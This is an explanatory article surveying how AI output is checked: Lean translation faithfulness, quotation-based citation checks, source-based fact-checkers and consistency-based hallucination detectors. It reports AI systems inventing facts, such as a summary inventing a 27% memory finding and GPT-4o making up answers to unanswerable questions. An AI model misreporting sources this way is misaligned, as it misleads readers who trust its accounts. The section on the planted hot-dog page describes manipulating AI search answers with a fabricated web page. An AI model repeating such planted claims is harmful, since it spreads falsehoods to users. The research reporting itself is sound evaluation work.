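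*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translating a statement into Lean changes its meaning. A system built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks, revised its attempts using Lean's error messages, and produced 198 translations that compiled. Two language models accepted 131 of these as faithful. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

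One of the statements was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that every matrix has an inverse, but Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a matrix without one as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers rated this translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so people can also disagree about whether a formal statement is right.

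Lean's error messages made translations more likely to compile, but many of the additional translations that compiled were unfaithful to what the user wanted to state. Used without other tools, the messages raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but failed the comparison from 9 to 76.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced compiling translations for about 95% of the statements without Lean's feedback. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these translations, but two stronger models reviewed the rejected ones and found only 4 real errors, about 1% of the translations that compiled. The true error rate could be higher because nobody reviewed the accepted translations, the textbooks may have been in the training data, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work.

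As translators improve, they make fewer errors, so a larger share of an automatic judge's rejections will be mistaken. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong translations and 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are justified, but if 1% are wrong, only 8% are justified.

Judges can also be too lenient. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports that an automatic judge rated 97.5% of one system's translations of a set of competition problems as correct, while human reviewers rated 62.7% as correct. Formal statements written by humans also contain errors of meaning. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports such errors in 16.4% of the human-written statements in one benchmark and 38.5% in another.

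*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automates part of the comparison between an English theorem and its formal translation. Its program generates some statements that should follow from the English theorem and some that should not, then uses Lean to test whether each follows from the formal version. The program detected 89.6% of mistranslations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful translations. Lean runs the tests mechanically, but a language model is still needed to determine what should follow from the English.

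### Citations and quotations

A program can look up a cited work in a library catalogue. This catches invented references, such as those that lawyers have submitted to courts, but it confirms only that the work exists. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April to summarise a 2018 paper that Illingworth had co-written. It was a qualitative study of poems that members of two community groups had written about environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not examined memory, and the figure appeared nowhere in it.

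Checking that the paper exists would not have caught the invented figure, because the paper is real, but searching its text for "27%" would have. Illingworth finds that newer models make fewer such errors but still overstate results, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. A search for words or numbers may miss this, since the same words and numbers can appear in the source.

A stricter approach is to make the model quote its source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from four clinical guidelines, and every model received the same relevant sections. The models had to follow each clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation. The evaluation then had four steps:

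1. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, picked out the sentences that made clinical claims.
2. A program checked whether each claim had a citation.
3. The program searched for the quotation in the cited section. It ignored differences in capitalisation and minor symbols, and it allowed an ellipsis.
4. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the matching quotations supported every part of the claim.

The third step is a mechanical check that the quoted words are in the section. A quotation can pass and still change their meaning. For example, an ellipsis could turn "should not take aspirin" into "should … take aspirin", although few quotations in the study contained one.

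| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

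Claude Opus 5's quotations were accurate but often incomplete. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, but its quotation mentioned the aspirin and its purpose and not the 12 weeks. For the last column of the table, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections for the missing evidence. It found enough to raise Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of the details missing from the quotations had a basis in the guidelines.

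To test the judge, two of the researchers independently labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.853 between the two researchers, and 0.858 and 0.810 between the judge and each of them. On the full set of answers, agreement between DeepSeek V4 Flash and two other model judges was lower, at 0.788 and 0.647. The judge therefore agreed with the two researchers about as well as they agreed with each other, but a different judge would have changed some verdicts. A fully supported claim could still be false if the guideline was out of date.

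### How many everyday claims are testable

There is no good estimate of what share of everyday claims a machine could test outright. In the study by Jiashuo Zhang and colleagues, 11 of the 14 models supplied matching quotations for more than 90% of their clinical claims. But the researchers chose questions that the guidelines could answer, and even then a matching quotation often left part of the claim unsupported. The translation rates for Lean come from mathematics, where terms have exact definitions. A program could test "the train to Leeds is usually late" against the operator's records, but only after someone defined "late" and "usually".

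## Support by a source is not the same as truth

A program can't calculate or prove when a museum opened, but it can look for a text that gives the date. Most automatic fact-checkers work this way. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early version, which deliberately measures whether a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general.

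Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, describe the difference using two theories of truth. Under the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the world. Under the coherence theory, it is true if it fits a given set of other statements. A checker that relies on a source applies the coherence theory. Given the Sherlock Holmes stories as its source, it would accept "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", even though Holmes is fictional.

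### One claim from start to finish

Google shows AI-generated answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of a New York Times article, reports that one of these answers gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum actually opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the next day.

Suppose a chatbot makes the same mistake and writes, "Bob Marley died in 1981. His home became a museum, and it opened in 1987." A typical checker would process the answer as follows:

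1. A language model splits it into three claims: Marley died in 1981, his home became a museum, and it opened in 1987.
2. The model rewrites each claim to stand alone. The third becomes "The Bob Marley Museum in Kingston, Jamaica, opened in 1987."
3. The model writes search queries, such as "Bob Marley Museum opening year".
4. A search engine returns pages, and the program keeps the most relevant passages. Suppose it returns the three pages that Google's answer linked to.
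5. A language model compares the claim with the passages. The first page is a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella posted photos of a visit, with no opening date. The second is a travel blog with inexact information about the opening. The third is the museum's Wikipedia page, which at the time gave both 1986 and 1987.
6. The program combines the verdicts on the three claims into a score for the answer.

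The third claim is false, but the verdict depends on which passages the model receives. If the program keeps only the Wikipedia sentence with 1987, the claim passes and the answer scores 100%. The search query can also affect the verdict, since a search for "Bob Marley Museum 1987" may favour pages that contain that year. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, avoids this problem by searching only for the subject's name.

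There is no standard rule for combining verdicts on the parts of a sentence. The checker in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) rejects a sentence if the evidence refutes any part of it and accepts the sentence only if the evidence supports every part. If the evidence conflicts, the checker labels the sentence "not enough information". A majority vote would be more lenient, because a sentence with two supported parts and one refuted part would pass. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a majority vote in one passage and the stricter rule in another, so it is unclear which produced its results.

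### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and people corrected the list. Other people then checked each fact against English Wikipedia. The score of a biography y is:

f(y) = supported facts in y ÷ all facts in y

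A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the biographies it agrees to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%. The formula assumes that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The last assumption didn't hold for the Wikipedia page on Marley's museum.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions. The version that worked best on ChatGPT's biographies estimated their score at 58.7%, within half a point of the human result. But a score can be accurate even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. If a checker wrongly accepts 10 claims out of 100 and wrongly rejects another 10, its score is exactly right, but a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when used as a checker, judged individual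 facts better than a smaller model did. But its estimated scores were often less accurate because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, and those errors didn't cancel out.

Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which searches Google and covers many topics. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls that SAFE makes to a model or search engine to check one relevant claim. Two calls make the claim self-contained and check its relevance, ten write and run five searches, and one gives the verdict.

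Wei and colleagues' scoring method also rewards answers for containing enough information. If an answer has T claims and the evidence supports S of them, the score is:

- precision P = S ÷ T
- recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

In F1@K, K is the number of supported facts a reader is assumed to want. If 24 of an answer's 30 claims are supported, its precision is 0.8. Its F1@K is 0.51 if K is 64 and 0.89 if K is 24. In results that *HalluLens* (2025) cites, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. F1@K therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular claim is true.

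### Accuracy of the newer checkers

Later checkers mostly change how the program splits the text and when it searches. VeriScore (2024) skips statements that nobody could verify. FIRE (2025) can keep searching until it has enough evidence to judge a claim. VeriFastScore (2025) collects evidence first, then uses a trained model to extract and judge the claims together. EAVer (2026) groups related claims so that one search can cover several.

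Zheng and colleagues compared these systems on a benchmark with 6,954 human-labelled claims, using macro F1 as Seo and colleagues did.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |
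| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 70.7 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

Even the best systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Without any search, GPT-4.1 had a higher macro F1 than the five older checkers, but it accepted more unsupported claims than four of them. On a second benchmark, all five older checkers had a higher macro F1 than GPT-4.1 alone. The comparison is limited because Zheng and colleagues designed EAVer themselves, ran the older methods with GPT-4.1 rather than a newer model, and scored only claims that matched an entry on the human list.

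Wang and colleagues also found weak results. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing would score 50%. SAFE averaged 53.5% with the small model GPT-4o mini. Their own system, ElementCheck, scored between 64.8% and 70.4%, depending on the model that ran it.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found the opposite kind of error. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had checked. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. On this evidence, its acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections. However, the claims came from versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose false statements may be easier to catch than a stronger model's. The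 percentages also exclude the claims on which the two researchers disagreed.

### How splitting changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues give the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If a program splits the sentence into four claims, one for each description, two are true, so the score is 50%. If it produces "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both are false, so the score is zero. If it extracts only "Babbage was a mathematician", the score is 100%.

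The same study used several methods to split biographies of 500 people, written by 12 language models, into claims. Depending on the method, an average of 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography followed from the original text, and the same biographies received different FActScores.

Rewriting claims to stand alone has a large effect too. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, scored one set of biographies in several ways:

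- When the program only split the text, the average score was 33.0%.
- When it then rewrote each claim to stand alone, the score was 46.0%.
- When it rewrote each sentence before splitting it, and the checker received that sentence as context, the score was 61.5%.

Some of the increase may be spurious. If a program adds "the American filmmaker" to several sentences about Quentin Tarantino before splitting them into claims, each sentence can produce the claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, and the answer gets credit for the same fact several times.

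These differences can arise even if the program splits answers almost without error. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented the original text, and 13 more needed context to be understood. But a sentence can be divided faithfully in many ways, and a model may divide it differently on a second run. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

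Splitting an answer into smaller pieces doesn't always make checking more accurate. In Wang and colleagues' study, SAFE split answers into 94 claims on average, VeriScore into 34, and ElementCheck into 17 or 18 sentences, yet SAFE was the least accurate of the three. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that the benefit of splitting varies with the length of the input and the strength of the checker.

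A score based on the share of supported claims can also reward padding. An answer about Marley's museum could score higher if it also included the claim that Kingston is the capital of Jamaica. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from a model whose training had rewarded supported claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the models that gave long answers.

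### When retrieved evidence misleads

More evidence doesn't necessarily make a checker more accurate. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) tested systems on 1,752 biomedical and health claims from five datasets, each labeled supported, contradicted or unaddressed. The systems received the claim alone, with abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, or with the dataset's reference evidence. The table shows the average macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

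| Input | Trained biomedical classifiers | Language models giving only a label |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| Claim and PubMed abstracts | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| Claim and reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

The right evidence helped both the classifiers and the language models, but abstracts retrieved from PubMed barely helped the language models and made the classifiers much worse. When a claim's original PubMed article was known, the search returned it in the top ten results only 22% of the time. A classifier could then receive an abstract on the right disease that didn't address the claim.

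The effect of retrieval depended on the type of claim. Retrieval raised the language models' macro F1 from 0.118 to 0.502 on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts, and from 0.291 to 0.486 on SciFact, which contains scientific claims. On PUBHEALTH, which contains broader public-health claims and made up more than half of the test, macro F1 fell from 0.257 to 0.224. News reports or official guidance may be better evidence for such claims than research abstracts.

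Deka and Singh tested only one database and one search method, so their results don't show that retrieval generally fails. They may also have overstated the benefit of the reference evidence, because about a third of the test claims shared their evidence with other parts of the dataset. Their main conclusions held when they removed the overlapping cases.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with general web searches. A version of ElementCheck detected 16% of unsupported sentences when given ten search results per sentence, but only 11% when given twenty. Adding a second search aimed at the uncertain parts of a sentence raised the figure for ten results to 52%.

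### How support and truth come apart

Even a checker that always found the most relevant page and interpreted it correctly would sometimes give the wrong verdict, because the page can be wrong. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an article that calls a Taylor Swift album "1988 (Taylor's Version)". The album is called "1989", so the article supports a summary that copies the mistake but not one that corrects it. A source can also become outdated. A page from 2021 supports the claim that the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall, which stopped being true in March 2022.

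When sources conflict, at least one must be wrong unless they mean different things. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922." Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a page with either year can be correct. The two years for Marley's museum can't both be right if they both refer to its opening. A "not enough information" verdict then reasonably describes that Wikipedia page, but the claim that the museum opened in 1987 is still false.

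Someone can also publish a false page that an AI then uses as a source. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, technology journalist Thomas Germain describes a tip that people could manipulate AI answers just by publishing an article on their own websites. Germain tested this with a post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which described an invented South Dakota championship and ranked Germain first. The Star reports that a day later, Google listed Germain first among half a dozen hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the South Dakota victory.

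A pipeline could easily accept the claim that Germain won this championship, because its meaning is clear, the page is relevant, and the text explicitly supports it. Nobody else had any reason to write about an event that never happened, so the search is unlikely to find a contradiction. Google replied that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples involve unrealistic searches. Few people do search for journalists who compete at eating hot dogs, but a planted page has the least competition on obscure subjects.

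When evidence for a true claim is missing, perhaps because the fact is new or little known, VeriScore gives the claim the same label as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for models that gave long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web pages had supported. The biographies were as true as before, although some of the web pages may have been wrong.

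*FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with a Wikipedia search had little effect on SAFE's results. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. But the counts could be highly correlated even if one version consistently found less support. *FactAlign* also tested different topics and was not limited to one article per person.

A system can deny a claim because it found no evidence for it. In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview answered that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. A Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death" appeared directly below the answer, so in this case evidence was available and the system failed to use it.

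Finally, a true claim can come with a link that doesn't support it. The startup Oumi found this in more than half of the accurate AI Overviews it tested in February 2026. Sentences with citations may also be no more accurate than those without. In Min and colleagues' study, PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. A checker that tests only the linked page would reject some true claims, while one that searches more widely might accept them but wouldn't show readers that the link fails to support the claim.

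### What human fact-checkers do differently

Human fact-checkers also rely on sources. Nobody can go back and watch the museum open, so a person would need documents or witnesses too. If relying on sources made it impossible to judge whether a claim is true, people couldn't do it either. A pipeline's reliance on sources therefore does not disqualify it. But human fact-checkers can also investigate where a source's information came from.

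The *Daily Gleaner* report is strong evidence because it was printed in May 1986. It can't have copied the year from a later website, and it could hardly have reported an opening that was still a year away. A program that counts pages would choose 1987, because several later pages give that year, but the report should outweigh them, especially since they may have copied one another.

For the hot-dog championship, a fact-checker could notice that the only source was the supposed winner's own website, and might then ask Germain who organised the event or contact the venue. These enquiries produce new evidence, whereas a search engine can only find what somebody has already published.

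Programs can do some of this work, and can easily compare publication dates when the dates are reliable. *LLMpedia* limits its web searches to 133 vetted domains and blocks Wikipedia and its copies, so the results can serve as a check separate from Wikipedia. A list like this would probably exclude Germain's website, but it could also exclude the only page that confirms an obscure fact. People still have to decide which publishers to trust, but they can do so once for thousands of claims.

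Search agents, which use the results of one search to choose the next step, work more like human fact-checkers than the early pipelines did. EAVer selects the claims that need a search and writes its own queries, and ElementCheck searches again when part of a sentence remains uncertain. But neither has a separate step for assessing who published a page and why, and neither contacts anyone. A user can tell a general-purpose agent to prefer original documents and look for independent confirmation, but none of these studies measured how reliably agents do this. An agent with an email account could write to Germain, but it would have to judge whether the reply was honest.

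## Confidence and consistency of the model's own answers

Several checkers judge a model's answer without looking for a source. They measure how probable the model's words were, ask the model to assess its own answer, or compare its repeated answers to one question. For example, when a chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, at least two had to be wrong, and a program could work this out without knowing the real title.

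### Token probabilities and self-assessment

A checker can combine the probabilities of an answer's tokens into a score for the whole answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Long answers have small products, so many checkers use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by this mean, so a high perplexity indicates improbable wording.

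A model may assign a low probability to the wording of an answer even when it is confident of the fact. For example, it might divide its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which all give the same answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found this problem when they asked several models 22,267 factual questions. One version of Mistral 7B gave only 13 wrong answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95. It seemed cautious because it answered in full sentences, in which words such as "the" and "official" lowered the mean. With the threshold at 0.80, the count rose to 1,473, more than the 1,341 for the model it was based on.

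A checker can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as a score, called P(True). Chauhan (2026) tested this score on several models and question sets in *DECK*. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.675 for GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. On questions that have no known answer, its AUROC fell to 0.331, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o made up an answer to about 91% of these questions, and P(True) was usually higher for the invented answers than for the appropriate responses.

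The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The tests described earlier found that the stated figure can be far too high, or nearly the same for every answer. Asking a model to admit uncertainty can also lose correct answers. Huang and colleagues told models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. For one model with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), this removed only 5.6% of the most confident errors and kept only 65% of the correct answers.

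### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) has the model answer the same prompt several times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and measures how well the extra answers agree with the original. For example, if a biography gives a chemist's birth year as 1931 and most of the extra biographies give other years, the date is suspect. The method can score each claim in a long text separately, but a program has to find the matching claim in each extra answer, where it may be worded differently or appear in a different place.

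Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question K times, often ten.
2. A program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" belong together as answers to the same question.
3. The program divides the size of each group by K to get its share, p.
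4. It computes the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, by adding up p ln p for all the groups and reversing the sign.

If ten answers form groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

The score describes the whole set of the model's answers to a question. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, every answer gets the same score of 0.90, although the six matching answers may be correct and the other four wrong. A checker that needs a score for a particular answer can use the share of answers in its group, a measure of self-consistency that is 0.6 for the largest group and 0.1 for the smallest.

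Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the entropy. If a model gives the same false answer 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 60% of trials, making the estimate exactly 0. More samples would reveal the occasional different answer, but they take more compute and the entropy would still be low.

No person has to judge the individual answers, but people still decide how similar two answers must be to count as the same, and how much entropy is enough to flag an answer. The first decision raises the problems of meaning discussed earlier, such as whether 1000 and 1000.3 are the same answer.

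### How semantic entropy has held up

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023. In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in Nature. They reported that the method detected confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary between attempts. They set aside errors that a model makes consistently, such as repeating a common misconception. Later researchers have tested how well the method works on wrong answers in general.

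Some of the early evidence for such detectors depended on a poor way of labelling answers. Many studies used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the answer and a reference answer. It then computes an F1 score from the shares of the answer's words and the reference's words that are in that sequence. A common rule labels an answer wrong if its score is below 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra" and a model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", one of the answer's six words matches, so the score is 0.29 and the correct answer counts as wrong. If the reference is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the false answer "Sydney is the capital of Australia" scores 0.83 and counts as correct.

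Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, showed how much a detector's score can depend on how the answers are labelled. They tested detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of questions, labelling the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. On one set, perplexity's AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the GPT-4o mini labels. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual, gives 31%.

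Semantic entropy's AUROC changed less than that of most other detectors when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's. With the judge's labels, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. Its average rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral. The judge's labels can be wrong too, but they were much closer to human verdicts than ROUGE-L's. On 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, the judge's agreement with people was 0.723 and ROUGE-L's was 0.142.

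ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong, so a detector that responds to length can appear to detect errors. On one set of questions, Janiak and colleagues raised a measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Length still predicted errors when the judge labeled the answers, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732, so grouping the answers by meaning worked only slightly better than measuring their length.

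Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found much weaker results with newer models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 on seven sets of tasks. On finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, it was 0.507, hardly better than guessing. The main reason was that the model's wrong answers to a question often had the same meaning. Depending on the task, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong, so the entropy was 0.

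Part of this failure came from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, instead of testing whether the answers entailed each other. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques, the resulting entropy had an AUROC of 0.500. A related measure, which used the degree of similarity without forming groups, scored 0.774 on the same answers. The grouping had therefore hidden useful variation in the answers. Two different amounts of money can be very similar in general meaning, so this method can put them in the same group.

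A score based mainly on token probabilities did better than semantic entropy on all seven tasks, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.81. However, each task had only 30 to 200 examples, and the differences between the leading methods were often within the margin of error.

Newer or larger models do not always make errors that are harder to detect. In Chauhan's tests, the best consistency score for TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.81 with Llama 3 8B but about 0.65 with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, the best consistency score had an AUROC of 0.67 with Llama and nearly 0.8 with the other two. A detector's score on one model and set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its performance on others.

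### Errors that a model repeats

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can give the same false answer every time, with high probability. Chauhan's DECK table, named after the initials of its four error types, classifies errors by whether the answers vary and how probable their tokens are. It also shows which checkers should detect each type. One of these checkers is a judge model, a language model that gives a verdict on another model's answer.

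| | Answers vary | Answers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: repeated sampling or a judge model | Entrenched: only a judge model with different training |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: any of the three methods | Knotted: token probability or a judge model |

An error can be entrenched without reflecting a widespread misconception. Chauhan suggests that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation may settle on a common one, such as "politician", and repeat it. On PopQA's 115 least-known subjects, 13% to 31% of responses fell in the "entrenched" cell and 38% to 50% in the "confabulation" cell, depending on the model. These percentages include correct responses, so they don't show how common each type of error is.

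Chauhan places about 72% of GPT-4o's responses to unanswerable questions in the "entrenched" cell, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o kept giving the same invented answer. The consistency score used for GPT-4o tested for identical wording and was 0 for every question, so it could not separate repeated answers from varied ones.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured repetition more directly in *The Detectability Gap*. They took questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA and put each one three times to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When all three answers were wrong, they called the error a "ghost" if at least two answers agreed and "flickering" if all three differed. Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" three times, but Noto plays football. Asked who composed "The Mission", a model answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors". The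 composer was Ennio Morricone.

Disagreement between the three answers separated flickering errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For ghost errors, the range was 0.34 to 0.55. An average over all errors hides this difference, because the overall AUROC is the average for the two types, weighted by how common they are. For the model LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77.4% of the errors were ghosts:

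0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 ≈ 0.61

The detector was excellent for about a quarter of the errors and useless for the rest, but a developer who saw only the 0.61 might conclude that it was slightly useful for all of them.

Darshan and colleagues point out that this result is partly circular, since they defined ghost errors by agreement and then tried to detect them by disagreement. They repeated the comparison with two other measures of how much the full responses varied. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

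A stricter test used a classifier based on information from a single answer, the model's confidence as it settled on each token. LLaDA and Dream, another of the models, are diffusion models, which fill in the tokens of an answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Ghost errors were still harder to detect than flickering ones, although the difference was clear in only one of three tests for Dream, while it was clear for LLaDA. The AUROC for ghost errors rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, so errors that repeated sampling misses may be detectable in other ways.

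Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the errors for three of the models but only 16% to 30% for Dream. These shares exclude every question that a model answered correctly at least once in three tries. Models also give wrong answers to such questions, and repeated sampling is well suited to finding those errors, so ghosts would make up a smaller share of all wrong answers.

Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. Of these, 181 were ghosts for LLaDA and flickering for Dream, 17 were the reverse, and only 67 were ghosts for both. A second model may therefore expose an error that the first one repeats, unless it has learned the same mistake.

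### Confident errors after training

Huang and colleagues attribute many confident errors to the later stages of training, which turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which had only been pretrained, with versions that had also received the later training. They counted an error as confident if the mean token probability was at least 0.95.

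The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors on the 22,267 questions, and the trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of at least tenfold for every pair. However, the counts differ between parts of the paper. For example, the trained version of Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another. The sizes of the increases are therefore uncertain, but the counts show an increase throughout.

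As a result, high token probability became much weaker evidence that an answer was true. By the paper's main count, about 4% of the base Mistral model's answers above the 0.95 threshold were wrong, compared with about 25% (1,366 of 5,499) for the trained version.

Huang and colleagues could follow the increase in one version of Llama 3.1 8B because its developers had published the model after each stage of training. The base model made 63 confident errors. Training on example answers raised the number to 258, and training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 621. A last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, raised it to 852.

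Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers widens the gap between their probabilities. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that the training formula always rewards a wider gap, even when the model has no information about the fact in question. When they limited the gap for Mistral 7B, the model made up to 35% fewer confident errors than with the usual method, and its accuracy did not fall.

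Resampling did little to expose these errors. Huang and colleagues took confident errors from Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B and had each model answer the same questions ten more times at a temperature of 0.7. They report that 68.4% of Mistral's errors and 72.3% of Qwen's persisted, but the paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are the share of errors that kept recurring or the share of new answers that repeated the error. Either way, the false answer usually came back. The correct answer appeared only about 7% of the time for Mistral and 6% for Qwen.

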